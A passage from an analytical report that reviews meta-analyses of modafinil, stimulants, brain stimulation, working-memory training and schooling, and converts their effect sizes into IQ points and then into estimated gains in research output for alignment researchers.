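| Stimulants, working memory | 0.13 | 0.06 | 2.0 → 0.9 |
| Theta stimulation, working memory | 0.41 | 0.08 | 6.1 → 1.2 |

The correction reduces the effect of theta stimulation by four-fifths, to 0.08, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.22, so the true effect could be zero. Hou and colleagues report this but still conclude that theta stimulation enhances working memory. A reader who used only their uncorrected estimate would start the conversion with five times the corrected value.

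Trim-and-fill can also overcorrect. It assumes that a lopsided plot comes from missing studies, but a plot can also be lopsided because the small trials did something different. Ilieva and colleagues warn that this may have happened with delayed memory, where one laboratory's unusual methods could explain the pattern. If so, 0.26 is too low. The method is most useful for flagging fragile results. An effect that barely changes after correction, such as the one for inhibitory control, is a safer input than one that falls by half or more, even if neither corrected value is exact.

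Roberts and colleagues' overall figure for modafinil may also be too high. If missing studies inflated it as much as they apparently inflated the effect of stimulants on working memory, the true value would be about 0.06, or 0.9 IQ points.

### Brain stimulation in healthy adults

*A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) gives the most useful number for alternating current in general. It pooled 93 comparisons from 50 studies and found an effect on performance of 0.16, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.21. The effect on reaction time was 0.06, which could easily be chance.

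The results varied widely with the rhythm and location of the current. Alpha rhythms (8 to 12 cycles per second) during a task had an effect of 0.04, while theta rhythms over the front of the brain had an effect of 0.39. The theta result fits theories of working memory, which give this region and rhythm an important role, but it is the highest figure from a long list of subgroups. Hou and colleagues' correction also removed most of the benefit of theta stimulation, and the two meta-analyses share some trials. Lee and colleagues found a lopsided funnel plot and added seven hypothetical results to balance it, so 0.16 is probably somewhat too high.

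A later trial gives another reason to distrust the theta result. *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation for recall, attention control* describes a relatively large experiment for the field, in which young adults took three common kinds of working-memory test. The researchers stimulated the front of the brain in one condition and an area further back in another, and found no reliable effect in either. Shrey Grover, who worked on a meta-analysis of more than 100 alternating-current studies, told Scientific American that the literature contains "a lot of conflicting findings".

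The effect on attention is somewhat larger than the overall average for alternating current. *Effects of publicly available non-invasive brain stimulation on attentional functions* gives 0.24 from 58 randomized trials, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.36. It too found signs of publication bias. Random-noise stimulation, in which the current fluctuates unpredictably, did worse, with a small and non-significant effect in *Effects of Transcranial Random Noise Stimulation On Cognitive Functions in Healthy Adults* (2026).

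The average effect is the only fair input until someone finds brain stimulation settings that work in new trials. The average may mix good and bad ways of stimulating the brain, but researchers can't use only the good ones without knowing which they are. Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, looked for them in 721 effects of direct current from 106 reports on healthy young adults. They examined ten features of the experiments, including the target region, the strength of the current, its duration and the number of sessions. Most features had no consistent advantage or disadvantage.

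The effect of direct current also varies widely between outcomes. Wang and colleagues' overall effect of 0.19 has an interval of 0.06 to 0.32, but that covers only the uncertainty about the average. They estimate that the true effect varies from one outcome to another with an SD of about 0.56, three times the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, more than a third are below zero. Someone who uses a stimulator for a particular task therefore can't count on getting the average effect, and may perform worse.

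### Training and its control groups

The results of training trials depend heavily on what the control group does, and there is no equivalent of the identical-looking pill used in drug trials. A passive control group only takes the tests twice, weeks apart. Between the tests, the training group spends hours on demanding exercises, meets the researchers many times and probably expects to improve. An active control group spends the same time on another activity that seems just as likely to help. Only a comparison with an active control group separates the effect of the training from the effects of effort, attention and expectation.

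The outcome measured matters as much as the control group. People who practise a memory task get better at it and often at similar tasks, which psychologists call near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones, such as better scores on reasoning tests after weeks of practice at remembering letters. Only far transfer is of much use for alignment research, because researchers don't need to be better at remembering letters.

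*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au et al., 2015) reported the most encouraging result. It pooled 20 studies of training on the n-back task, in which people watch a sequence of items and say whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.24 SDs, which the paper equated to 3 or 4 IQ points. This would be twice the effect of modafinil without a daily pill, and fluid intelligence is close to what an IQ test measures.

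The gain disappears with a stricter choice of control group. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of “Far Transfer”* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) examined 87 publications on many kinds of working-memory training in children and adults. Training improved performance on other working-memory tasks, but comparisons with active control groups showed no convincing evidence of improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019), which pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses, reached a similar conclusion. It also covered other kinds of training, such as music and video games, and estimated the average far transfer at about zero after allowing for placebo effects and publication bias.

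The value to convert for working-memory training is its extra gain over an active control activity, which is about zero. The control activity may itself improve the mind and so hide a real benefit of training, but that would mean an ordinary activity works as well as the special exercises.

Adding brain stimulation to training doesn't clearly solve the problem of transfer. In Wang and colleagues' trials, the control group did the same training with sham stimulation, so the result shows what the current adds to the training. It added 0.42 on tasks that people had practised and 0.13 (interval −0.04 to 0.30) on working-memory tasks that they hadn't. The difference between these two figures could be chance (p = .076). But even the unpractised tasks all measured working memory, and some closely resembled the practised ones, so 0.13 is little evidence about far transfer. It is still the better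 of the two figures to use, since 0.42 mostly measures how well people learned an exercise.

A sham or placebo works only if participants can't tell what they are getting. Stimulation can make the skin tingle or itch, and in some alternating-current trials people saw flickering lights. Of the 56 alternating-current studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 41 did not report whether the experimenters or assessors knew who was getting the real current. Wang and colleagues rated 34 of the 40 sets of results in their analysis as raising some concerns about bias, five as high risk and one as low risk. If expectation raised the scores of people who correctly guessed they were getting real stimulation, even the comparisons with sham stimulation overestimate its effect.

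### How long the effect lasts

Enhancement would have to last for years to help a researcher throughout a long project, but most trials last a few hours. In Ilieva and colleagues' meta-analysis, participants took one dose and began the tests between 30 minutes and 4.5 hours later. Ilieva and colleagues found only one study of repeated doses and excluded it because it was too different from the rest. The main modafinil trials also used single doses, and Kelley and colleagues included the lack of evidence on long-term effects in healthy adults in their main finding.

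We can't infer a long-term effect from these results. The benefit may shrink with daily use if the body adapts to the drug, and the user may lose some of the gain the next day if the drug disturbs sleep. The effect may also persist. A cautious conversion applies the effect size only to the hours after a dose. Suppose a researcher takes modafinil on two working days out of five and the effect lasts the whole day. The drug then affects at most 40% of their work, and a gain of 0.12 SDs on those days averages out to about 0.05 SDs over the week. Treating 0.12 as a permanent gain would overstate the average by a factor of 2.5.

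Stimulation has a similar limit. In 48 of Lee and colleagues' 56 studies, participants had a single session, and most took the tests while the current was on. Combining direct current with training is more promising in this respect. Wang and colleagues found an effect of 0.18 in the 10 studies that tested people again later, almost the same as immediately after training. The interval runs from 0.00 to 0.36, so there may be no lasting benefit. The follow-up estimate also combines practised and unpractised tasks.

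The formula from the first section accounts for temporary effects through u, the share of the field's work that the treatment reaches. A researcher who takes a drug on two days out of five should count for 0.4 in u, but the effect size should stay at 0.12, because reducing both would count the same limitation twice.

### The values to convert

The table's intervals for the modafinil and methylphenidate results of Roberts and colleagues come from the results' p-values. None of the table's intervals allows for differences between volunteers and working scientists. Where a correction for missing studies exists, the table gives the corrected value. The running modafinil example keeps its starting effect size of 0.12, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 3 IQ points.

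| Treatment | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Studies | Control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil (Roberts and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 14 | placebo | hours after a dose |
| Modafinil (*The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*) | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 19 | placebo | hours after a dose |
| Methylphenidate (Roberts and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.33 | 24 | placebo | hours after a dose |
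| d-Amphetamine (Roberts and colleagues) | no effect found | not given | 10 | placebo | hours after a dose |
| Stimulants, inhibitory control (Ilieva and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 24 | placebo | hours after a dose |
| Stimulants, working memory (Ilieva and colleagues) | 0.06, corrected | −0.08 to 0.20 | 20 | placebo | hours after a dose |
| Alternating current, all tests (Lee and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 50 | sham | during or soon after a session |
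| Theta alternating current, working memory (Hou and colleagues) | 0.08, corrected | −0.05 to 0.22 | 21 | sham | during or soon after a session |
| Direct current added to training, unpractised tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 | 19 | sham with the same training | after training; later benefit uncertain |
| Working-memory training, far transfer (Melby-Lervåg and colleagues) | about 0 | includes 0 | 87 publications | active | soon after training |
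| Sleep, for people deprived of it (Lim and Dinges) | 0.1 (reasoning) to 0.8 (attention) | varies by task | 70 articles | rested state | until the next loss of sleep |

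## Converting an effect size into IQ points

The conversions so far have used a naive rule, IQ points = 15 × d, which converts modafinil's d of 0.12 to 1.8 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) used the same rule in *How much does education improve intelligence?* to estimate how much a year of school adds to IQ. The rule is correct if d uses the standard deviation of scores across people, those people vary as much as the general population, and the test behaves like a full IQ test. It doesn't account for how long the gain lasts.

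### The standard deviation behind d

In a crossover trial, where each person takes both the drug and the placebo, researchers sometimes divide the average gain by the SD of people's individual changes instead of the SD of their scores. This usually makes the effect look larger, because people who do well on the placebo tend to do well on the drug too, so changes vary less than scores.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the change-score version d_z and gives an example in which ten people rate two films, with average ratings one point apart. The ratings have SDs of 0.82 and 0.95, but the differences between each person's two ratings have an SD of 0.67. The one-point gap is an effect of 1.13 by the ordinary method and 1.50 as d_z.

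IQ describes how people differ from one another, so the conversion needs the SD across people. If r is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions, and the scores are equally spread in both, then

d = d_z × √(2(1 − r))

At r = 0.8, a d_z of 0.5 converts to an effect size of 0.32, which is 4.7 IQ points rather than the naive 7.5. The two effect sizes are equal at r = 0.5, and d_z is smaller when r is below 0.5.

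Dividing the t statistic of a paired test by the square root of the number of participants gives d_z. The correlation between the paired scores is harder to find because authors seldom report it, according to *What do meta-analysts need in primary studies?*. That was one reason *Assessing the Evidential Value of Mental Fatigue and Exercise Research* pooled d_z values without converting them. Multiplying such a pooled effect by 15 would usually give too many IQ points.

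When a trial doesn't report the correlation, we can use one from another study of the same test. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) had 255 students take 24 computerized tests twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two attempts ranged from 0.34 on a letter-comparison test to 0.80 on a new version of the Stroop test of attention. A d_z of 0.5 would therefore become 0.57 at the lowest correlation and 0.32 at the highest.

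Modafinil's effect size of 0.12 needs no such correction, because Roberts and colleagues divided by the pooled SD of scores within each condition. They assumed a correlation of 0.70 for trials that reported none, but used it only to calculate standard errors. If 0.12 had been a d_z, converting it with that correlation would have given 0.09, or 1.4 IQ points.

Some treatments also change how much scores vary, for example by helping weak performers most. In that case, Lakens recommends dividing by the SD of the untreated scores. This suits the IQ scale because publishers set its SD of 15 by testing untreated people.

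### The spread of ability in the sample

The same gain also gives a larger d in a group whose scores vary less. If a trial finds d = 0.12 on an IQ test among students whose IQs have an SD of 10, the gain is 1.2 points instead of 1.8:

IQ points = SD of IQ in the sample × d

The volunteers in the modafinil trials were about 25 years old on average. Many were presumably students, and universities select people partly for doing well on tests, so the SD of the volunteers' IQs was plausibly well below 15.

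But the full correction applies only to tests that measure little apart from general ability. On a task with a general-ability loading of 0.6, selecting clever people narrows only the 36% of the variance that comes from general ability. If the SD of IQ falls from 15 to 10, the SD of the task scores falls by only about 11%:

√(0.36 × (10/15)² + 0.64) ≈ 0.89

An effect of 0.12 on this task then converts to 1.6 IQ points under the naive rule. A narrow range of IQ in the sample is a minor problem for the short tasks that most enhancement trials use.

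### General ability or a single skill

It matters far more what the treatment changes. If a drug raises general ability by one SD, scores on a task with a loading of 0.6 rise by only 0.6 SDs, because the task also depends on other things. To recover the change in general ability, divide by the loading:

gain in general ability = 15 × d / loading

For modafinil this gives 15 × 0.12 / 0.6 = 3 points, so the naive rule would be too pessimistic. But the drug might help only with something specific to the task, such as reacting quickly to a light. The task score would still rise by 0.12 SDs, but general ability would not improve. A trial with a single task can't distinguish these cases. If half of the score gain came through general ability, the gain would be 1.5 IQ points.

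The first section's formula for the field's output includes k to account for this, described there as the share of the test gain that reflects general ability. Under the assumptions here, k ranges from 0 to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. It can exceed 1 because the score on a task with a low loading reflects only part of a change in general ability.

Multiplying by the loading instead, which would give 1.1 points, is a way to estimate one person's ability from a test score, not the effect of a drug. Among untreated people, those who score 0.12 SDs higher on the task are on average only 0.07 SDs higher in general ability, because luck and specific skills account for much of the difference. Dividing by the loading already corrects for measurement error, which lowers the loading, so a separate correction for the test's reliability would be a mistake.

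### A battery of ten tests

A full IQ test adds up scores on several different subtests. Suppose there are ten, each with an SD of 1, and the average correlation between them is 0.5. The total then has an SD of

√(10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 7.4

where 10 is the sum of the tests' own variances and 90 is the number of ordered pairs of different tests.

Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 SDs. If it raised scores by that much on one of the ten tests and had no effect on the others, the total would rise by 0.43/7.4 = 0.058 SDs, or about 0.9 IQ points. The naive rule of multiplying the effect size by 15 would give 6.5 points. If a drug improved every test by 0.12 SDs, the total would rise by 1.2/7.4 = 0.16 SDs, or about 2.4 points. The smaller effect adds nearly three times as much to IQ because it applies to all ten tests.

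The 2.4 points are also more than the naive 1.8, because total scores on ten tests vary less between people than they would if every test measured the same thing perfectly. Each person's lucky and unlucky results partly cancel, as do their particular strengths and weaknesses. Modafinil's 0.12 is an average over tests from eight areas of cognition. If the drug helps in all eight, 2.4 is a better estimate than 1.8 of what it would add to a full IQ score.

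The result doesn't depend much on the assumed correlation. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) analysed ten tests that about 1,090 Scots took at around age 70. The average correlation between those tests was 0.39, and at that value a gain of 0.12 standard deviations on every test adds 2.7 IQ points.

Even a gain on all ten tests may not be a gain in general ability, since greater alertness or effort could slightly improve every score.

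### Telling the cases apart

The more thorough method is a latent-variable model, in which an unobserved quantity, such as general ability, accounts for the correlations between tests. Researchers compare how well two versions of the model fit the data. In one, the treatment acts on general ability, so it raises each test score in proportion to the test's loading, which is how strongly the test is related to general ability. In the other, the treatment acts directly on particular tests. This comparison requires a varied set of tests and preferably hundreds of participants, but most stimulant trials have a few dozen.

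The method of correlated vectors is simpler. If a treatment raises general ability by 0.2 SDs, a test with a loading of 0.8 should gain 0.16 SDs and a test with a loading of 0.4 should gain 0.08. Researchers therefore list the gain and loading for every test in a battery and correlate the two lists. A strong positive correlation suggests a gain in general ability, and a negative one suggests a gain in specific skills.

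Lim and Dinges found that sleep loss impaired attention by about 0.8 SDs but reasoning by only 0.1. If sleep loss lowered general ability, it should impair reasoning more than attention, because reasoning tests generally have higher loadings on general ability. In Robison and colleagues' data, for example, Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test, correlated at 0.55 with a paper-folding puzzle but at only 0.23 with a simple vigilance test. It would therefore be wrong to convert the 0.8 into 12 IQ points, or into 20 by dividing by a loading of 0.6.

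The method of correlated vectors can also mislead:

- A battery may have only ten tests, so the correlation rests on ten pairs of numbers. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.86.
- Noisy tests have both lower loadings and smaller effect sizes. This alone can make gains line up with loadings, whatever the treatment did.
- Loadings depend on what else is in the battery. Adding more vocabulary tests raises the loadings of the verbal tests already there.
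- A high correlation doesn't require every test to improve. Suppose ten tests have loadings spread fairly evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and a treatment adds 0.2 SDs to the three with the highest loadings and nothing to the other seven. The correlation is about 0.8, even though most of the battery did not move.

The last problem is the most serious, because a course in reasoning puzzles could produce this pattern. A latent-variable model or the gains on each test would reveal that scores on the other seven tests did not change, so a paper that reports only the correlation deserves little weight.

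### Retesting and working-memory training

People usually score higher when they retake a test, but nobody thinks an hour of testing makes them much more intelligent. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* cites meta-analyses with average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 SDs when people repeat the same test, and 0.22 or 0.23 SDs when the second test is equivalent but has different questions. The naive rule converts these to about 6 points and 3.4 points. On that scale, retesting with an equivalent test raises scores nearly twice as much as modafinil does. Scores rise until about the third attempt and then level off, according to a meta-analysis that *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes.

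*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists the possible causes of these gains as a real increase in ability, less interference from irrelevant factors, and better skills and strategies for the particular test. The gap between the two kinds of retest suggests that more than a third of the gain on identical tests comes from having seen the questions before. The rest could come from any of the three causes.

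Scores can also fall. The students in Robison and colleagues' study improved by 0.41 SDs on the new Stroop test and by 0.31 on a letter-pattern test, but did 0.45 SDs worse on Raven's matrices. The Raven's result would be a loss of nearly 7 IQ points in two weeks. Raven's correlates with the other tests about as strongly as any in the battery, but the students' general ability surely didn't fall that far. The second sitting used different items, which may have been harder, and the students may have been less motivated. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake changes like these for the effect of a treatment, since most of the effects in the last section are smaller.

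Working-memory training quite clearly fails the test for general ability. Suppose it raised scores by 0.3 SDs on a working-memory task with a loading of 0.6, entirely by raising general ability. General ability would have risen by 0.5 SDs, and scores on a reasoning test with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.4 SDs. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no convincing improvement in reasoning when they compared training with active control groups. Robison and colleagues estimate the underlying correlation between working memory and reasoning at 0.72, so even a strong correlation across people does not mean that a gain in one ability will produce a gain in the other.

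### What a year of school adds

Schooling has the best evidence of any method for raising IQ scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled 142 effects from 42 datasets, with more than 600,000 participants. People who stay in school longer tend to have had higher scores already, so the meta-analysis included only studies that used one of three designs to account for this.

| Design | Comparison | Points per extra year | After correction for publication bias |
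|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | people with similar scores in childhood but different amounts of education | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Policy change | people before and after a rise in the school-leaving age | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Entry cutoff | children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The entry-cutoff result is the least useful for comparison with other treatments. Its studies tested children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no such study that followed the children into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points), so some of it is knowledge of the curriculum.

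Part of the 1.2 points may come from measurement error rather than education. Childhood tests measure ability imperfectly, so matching people on their scores doesn't fully match them on ability. Suppose two pupils both score 110 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. One belongs to a group that averages 100 and leaves school early, and the other to a group that averages 115 and goes to university. The best estimates of their true scores are about 108 and 111. That 3-point gap would appear in a later comparison even if university didn't raise ability, and over three years of study it would look like a gain of 1 point a year. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection and reports a smaller effect of higher education after accounting for test reliability.

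The policy-change studies avoid this problem, because pupils did not choose when the law changed. Pupils got the extra year at about age 15 on average and took the later test at about 48, and the gain did not shrink significantly with age. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* compares people genetically inclined towards more or less schooling and estimates a similar gain of 0.16 SDs per year, or 2.4 points. That estimate would be too high if some of the same genes also raise intelligence directly. A reasonable range for lasting gains in adults is 1 to 2.5 points per year of schooling.

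Nobody has settled whether these points reflect general ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad category of test, including reasoning and memory, but most of their studies analysed tests one at a time and could not separate general ability from specific skills. School exists mainly to teach knowledge and procedures. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that these may also improve performance on reasoning tests by giving people better strategies.

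Ritchie and colleagues used a latent-variable model to test whether education raises general ability or only improves performance on particular tests. The Scots in their study had taken an intelligence test at 11, so the researchers could control for differences that existed before some of them left school. They compared three versions of the model. In the first, education raised only general ability. In the second, it also directly improved scores on two tests. In the third, it had no effect on general ability but directly improved scores on seven of the ten tests. The third version fitted significantly better than either of the others. Education did not improve scores on two memory-span tests and one in which people rearrange letters and numbers in their heads, though a gain in general ability should have raised those scores too.

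This is decent evidence against a gain in general ability, but it is far from conclusive. The three versions fit almost equally well on the usual measures of absolute fit. The participants took only one test as children, and they took the later tests more than fifty years after leaving school, so an early gain in general ability could have faded. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a 2013 meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, which found that the Flynn effect, the rise in scores over the twentieth century, was larger on tests with lower loadings on general ability. That rise may therefore also reflect better performance on many tests with little change in general ability.

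A year of school is still a useful comparison for a claimed gain in IQ. Modafinil raises IQ by roughly as much as an extra year of school under the naive rule, but only for a few hours. The comparison doesn't extend to large gains, because no rigorous study has tested whether the effects of successive years add up. Also, raising the school-leaving age mostly affects pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as they could, and few of them would have become researchers.

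### Hours of effect and ordinary variation

A drug changes a person's scores for part of a day, unlike a year of school, which changes them for decades. Most of the trials that Roberts and colleagues pooled began testing 90 to 150 minutes after the dose. When a trial tested people several times, the researchers used the result closest to the drug's peak level in the blood, which for modafinil comes after about 3.5 hours. When a trial compared several doses, they used the highest. So the effect size of 0.12 describes a strong dose at a favourable time, and the average over a whole working day is probably lower.

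The average gain over working time is

average gain = IQ points × share of working hours covered

If modafinil works for only six hours of an eight-hour day, the share of working time it affects falls from 0.4 to 0.3 for the researcher who takes it two days out of five. The naive gain of 1.8 IQ points then averages 0.54 points over the week. In the formula for the field's output, this share belongs in u.

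One person could not detect a gain of this size by taking IQ tests. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 8 points as the average difference between two scores from the same person 30 days apart. If these differences are normally distributed, their SD is about 10 points. Someone who took one test on modafinil and one on a placebo would score higher on modafinil about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing. That person would need about 240 pairs of tests to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, even without practice effects.

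Most of that 8-point difference is measurement error, so it is a poor guide to how much the person's thinking varies. Robison and colleagues found that the particular day explained very little of the variance in their test scores. They also cite Hermes and Stelling's study of applicants for pilot jobs, which attributed 5% of the variance to the day. If the same is true of IQ tests, real day-to-day variation has an SD of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. A gain of 1.8 points would then make an ordinary day better than about 70% of that person's days. A researcher might value that, but it is well within their normal day-to-day variation.

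### The converted values

The table applies three conversions to the effect sizes from the previous section:

- The low value is 5 × d. It assumes an IQ-like test, a sample with an SD of 10, and that half of the gain is general ability.
- The naive value is 15 × d.
- The high value is 25 × d. It assumes that the whole gain comes from general ability and that the test has a loading of 0.6.

These correspond to k = 0.33, 1 and 1.67 in the formula for the field's output. The half in the low value is an assumption. A treatment that improves only a test-specific skill adds nothing to general ability, whatever its d. All the values apply while the treatment is working, and they leave out the uncertainty in d. For schooling, the low and high values come from the different research designs instead.

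| Treatment and outcome | d | Low | Naive | High | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | hours |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 | hours |
| Stimulants, inhibitory control | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | hours |
| Stimulants, working memory (corrected) | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | hours |
| Alternating current, all tests | 0.16 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | during or soon after a session |
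| Theta alternating current, working memory (corrected) | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | during or soon after a session |
| Direct current added to training, unpractised tasks | 0.13 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | uncertain |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | about 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none shown |
| Sleep for people deprived of it, reasoning | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | until the next loss of sleep |
| One extra year of school | 0.23 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.2 | decades, for the lower estimates |

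## Converting IQ points and task gains into research output

To convert IQ points into research output, we need to know how much more people produce per point. The first section used an invented figure of 1%. We can replace it with evidence by multiplying the IQ points by statistics from studies of people at work. Alternatively, we can skip IQ and look at how people on stimulants performed in tasks that resemble work, such as chess. For modafinil, the IQ calculation gives an estimate of about 2% more output, but people in the task trials showed no overall improvement.

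### The route through IQ

output gain = (IQ points / 15) × r × SD of output

Dividing a gain in IQ points by 15 converts it to SDs of ability. Multiplying by r, the correlation between ability and job performance, gives the expected improvement in SDs of performance. Multiplying that by the SD of output, expressed as a share of the average worker's output, gives the expected percentage gain in output relative to that average.

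Industrial psychologists estimate r by giving applicants or employees an ability test and correlating the scores with job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A much-cited 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.31 and lists a newer estimate of 0.23.

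The drop comes mostly from one statistical correction. When an employer hires the best scorers, the staff's scores vary less than the applicants' did. This narrower range lowers the correlation, so researchers scale it back up. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, an earlier paper by the same team, calculated that hiring the top half of applicants by test score alone would cut the SD of scores to 60% of its original size, which calls for a correction of 67%. But in about 80% of the studies, the people tested were current employees who had been hired by other methods, such as interviews. Those methods correlate with ability tests at 0.5 or less, so the SD usually stays above 90% of its original size and hardly any correction is needed. Earlier meta-analyses had applied the large correction to every study.

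*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes the lower figure, arguing that the correction is also right for people already in the job. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no good basis for one, so 0.31 may be a little low. The average also mixes simple jobs with complex ones, where ability probably matters more. Even so, 0.31 is a better starting value than 0.51, because the method behind 0.51 had a clear flaw.

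Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found that the SD of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. These figures exclude sales jobs, where output varies more. Research is presumably among the most complex jobs. If output follows a normal curve, an SD of 48% means that about one worker in seven produces at least 50% more than average.

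With the naive value of 1.8 IQ points, modafinil then gives

(1.8 / 15) × 0.31 × 0.48 ≈ 0.018

or 1.8% more output while the drug is working. Two points would give 2.0%. The output gain per IQ point, called b in the formula for the field's output, is 0.31 × 0.48 / 15, or 1.0%. The invented value was right by luck.

The next table shows how the 1.8% figure for modafinil changes with the two inputs. The last column describes a field where output varies far more from person to person than in the jobs Hunter and colleagues studied.

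| Correlation of ability with performance | SD of output 32% | SD of output 48% | SD of output 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (newer estimate) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.31 (Sackett and colleagues) | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.51 (Schmidt and Hunter) | 2.0% | 2.9% | 6.1% |

The uncertainty about how many IQ points modafinil adds matters at least as much. With r at 0.31 and an SD of 48%, the low estimate of 0.6 points implies a 0.6% gain in output, and the high estimate of 3.0 points implies 3.0%. The correlation also varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below 0.13 in about a tenth of settings. A correlation of 0.13 would reduce modafinil's gain from 1.8% to 0.7%.

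Dividing by 15 assumes that the workers in these studies vary in IQ as much as the general population. People who apply for the same job are usually more alike. If their IQs had an SD of 12, the right divisor would be 12 and the gain would be 2.2%. The formula also assumes that supervisors' ratings measure output, which is more problematic because a supervisor may rate someone highly for being pleasant and punctual.

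### Evidence from mathematicians and inventors

Few of those workers were scientists, so it helps to check the 1% figure against people who do research. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed several thousand Americans who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about age 13. Even within the top 1% of ability, those in the highest quarter earned more doctorates and patents and published more scientific papers than those in the lowest quarter. On a normal curve, the averages of these two quarters are about 11 IQ points apart. Each doubling of output between them would mean a gain of about 7% per point, if the entrance test ranks people as an IQ test would. A gain that large is possible in this group, but the test mostly measured mathematics, and people who are good at mathematics at 13 are more likely to choose careers that lead to patents.

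Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied an even more select group, contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, secondary-school students from about 100 countries try to solve six hard problems. They took all 4,710 people who competed for the last time between 1981 and 2000, and looked up their doctorates in mathematics and their publications and citations up to 2015. They compared people who competed for the same country in the same year. The average score was 16 out of 42, with an SD of 11.

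| Outcome | Average for participants | Increase per Olympiad point | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point | 5% |
| Publications | about 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Citations | about 34 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 percentage points | 10% |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points | 15% |

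The last column is calculated from Agarwal and Gaule's rounded results, and its bottom row is based on only about nine medallists. Even so, scores clearly predict exceptional achievements much better than they predict ordinary papers. Agarwal and Gaule found the same pattern when they compared Olympiad participants with other mathematicians. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. Points on the hardest problems also predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

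Converting these results into output per IQ point requires an assumption about how scores relate to IQ, because nobody gave the participants IQ tests. An increase of 2.6% per Olympiad point is about 29% per SD of scores. If one SD of scores corresponded to 15 IQ points, publications would rise by 1.9% per IQ point. The participants' IQs probably varied much less than that, and if one SD corresponded to only 5 IQ points, the figure would be 5.7%. But scores also reflect training and an interest in mathematics, both of which increase publications independently of IQ. The publication figure also partly reflects high scorers' greater likelihood of becoming mathematicians, an effect a drug can't have on someone who already has a research job.

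Circumstances also mattered a lot. Participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers in mathematics than participants from rich countries with the same Olympiad score. That gap is as large as the gap between participants who scored 13 points apart. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gaps between countries could raise the participants' total publications by 10%, several times the gain the IQ route predicts for modafinil.

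Finland has IQ scores for a whole population of possible inventors because its armed forces test conscripts. In *Living the American Dream in Finland*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016) linked these scores to patents and census records. They attributed 81.7% of the explained variation in who became an inventor to people's own education and 16.8% to IQ. In a later version, excerpted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounts for 66% and parents' education for 16%.

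IQ's share quadrupled between the two versions, presumably because the later model left out people's own education. People with higher IQs stay in education longer, so in a model that includes education, much of IQ's effect is counted as education's. Neither share can be converted into a slope, because both are fractions of what the model explained, which may be very little. Agarwal and Gaule describe the Finnish correlation between IQ and invention as significant but relatively weak. The Finnish results support a link between IQ and invention that is stronger than the link between IQ and becoming a doctor or a lawyer, but they can't be used to choose between 1% and 5% per point.

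### Differences between people and the effect of a treatment

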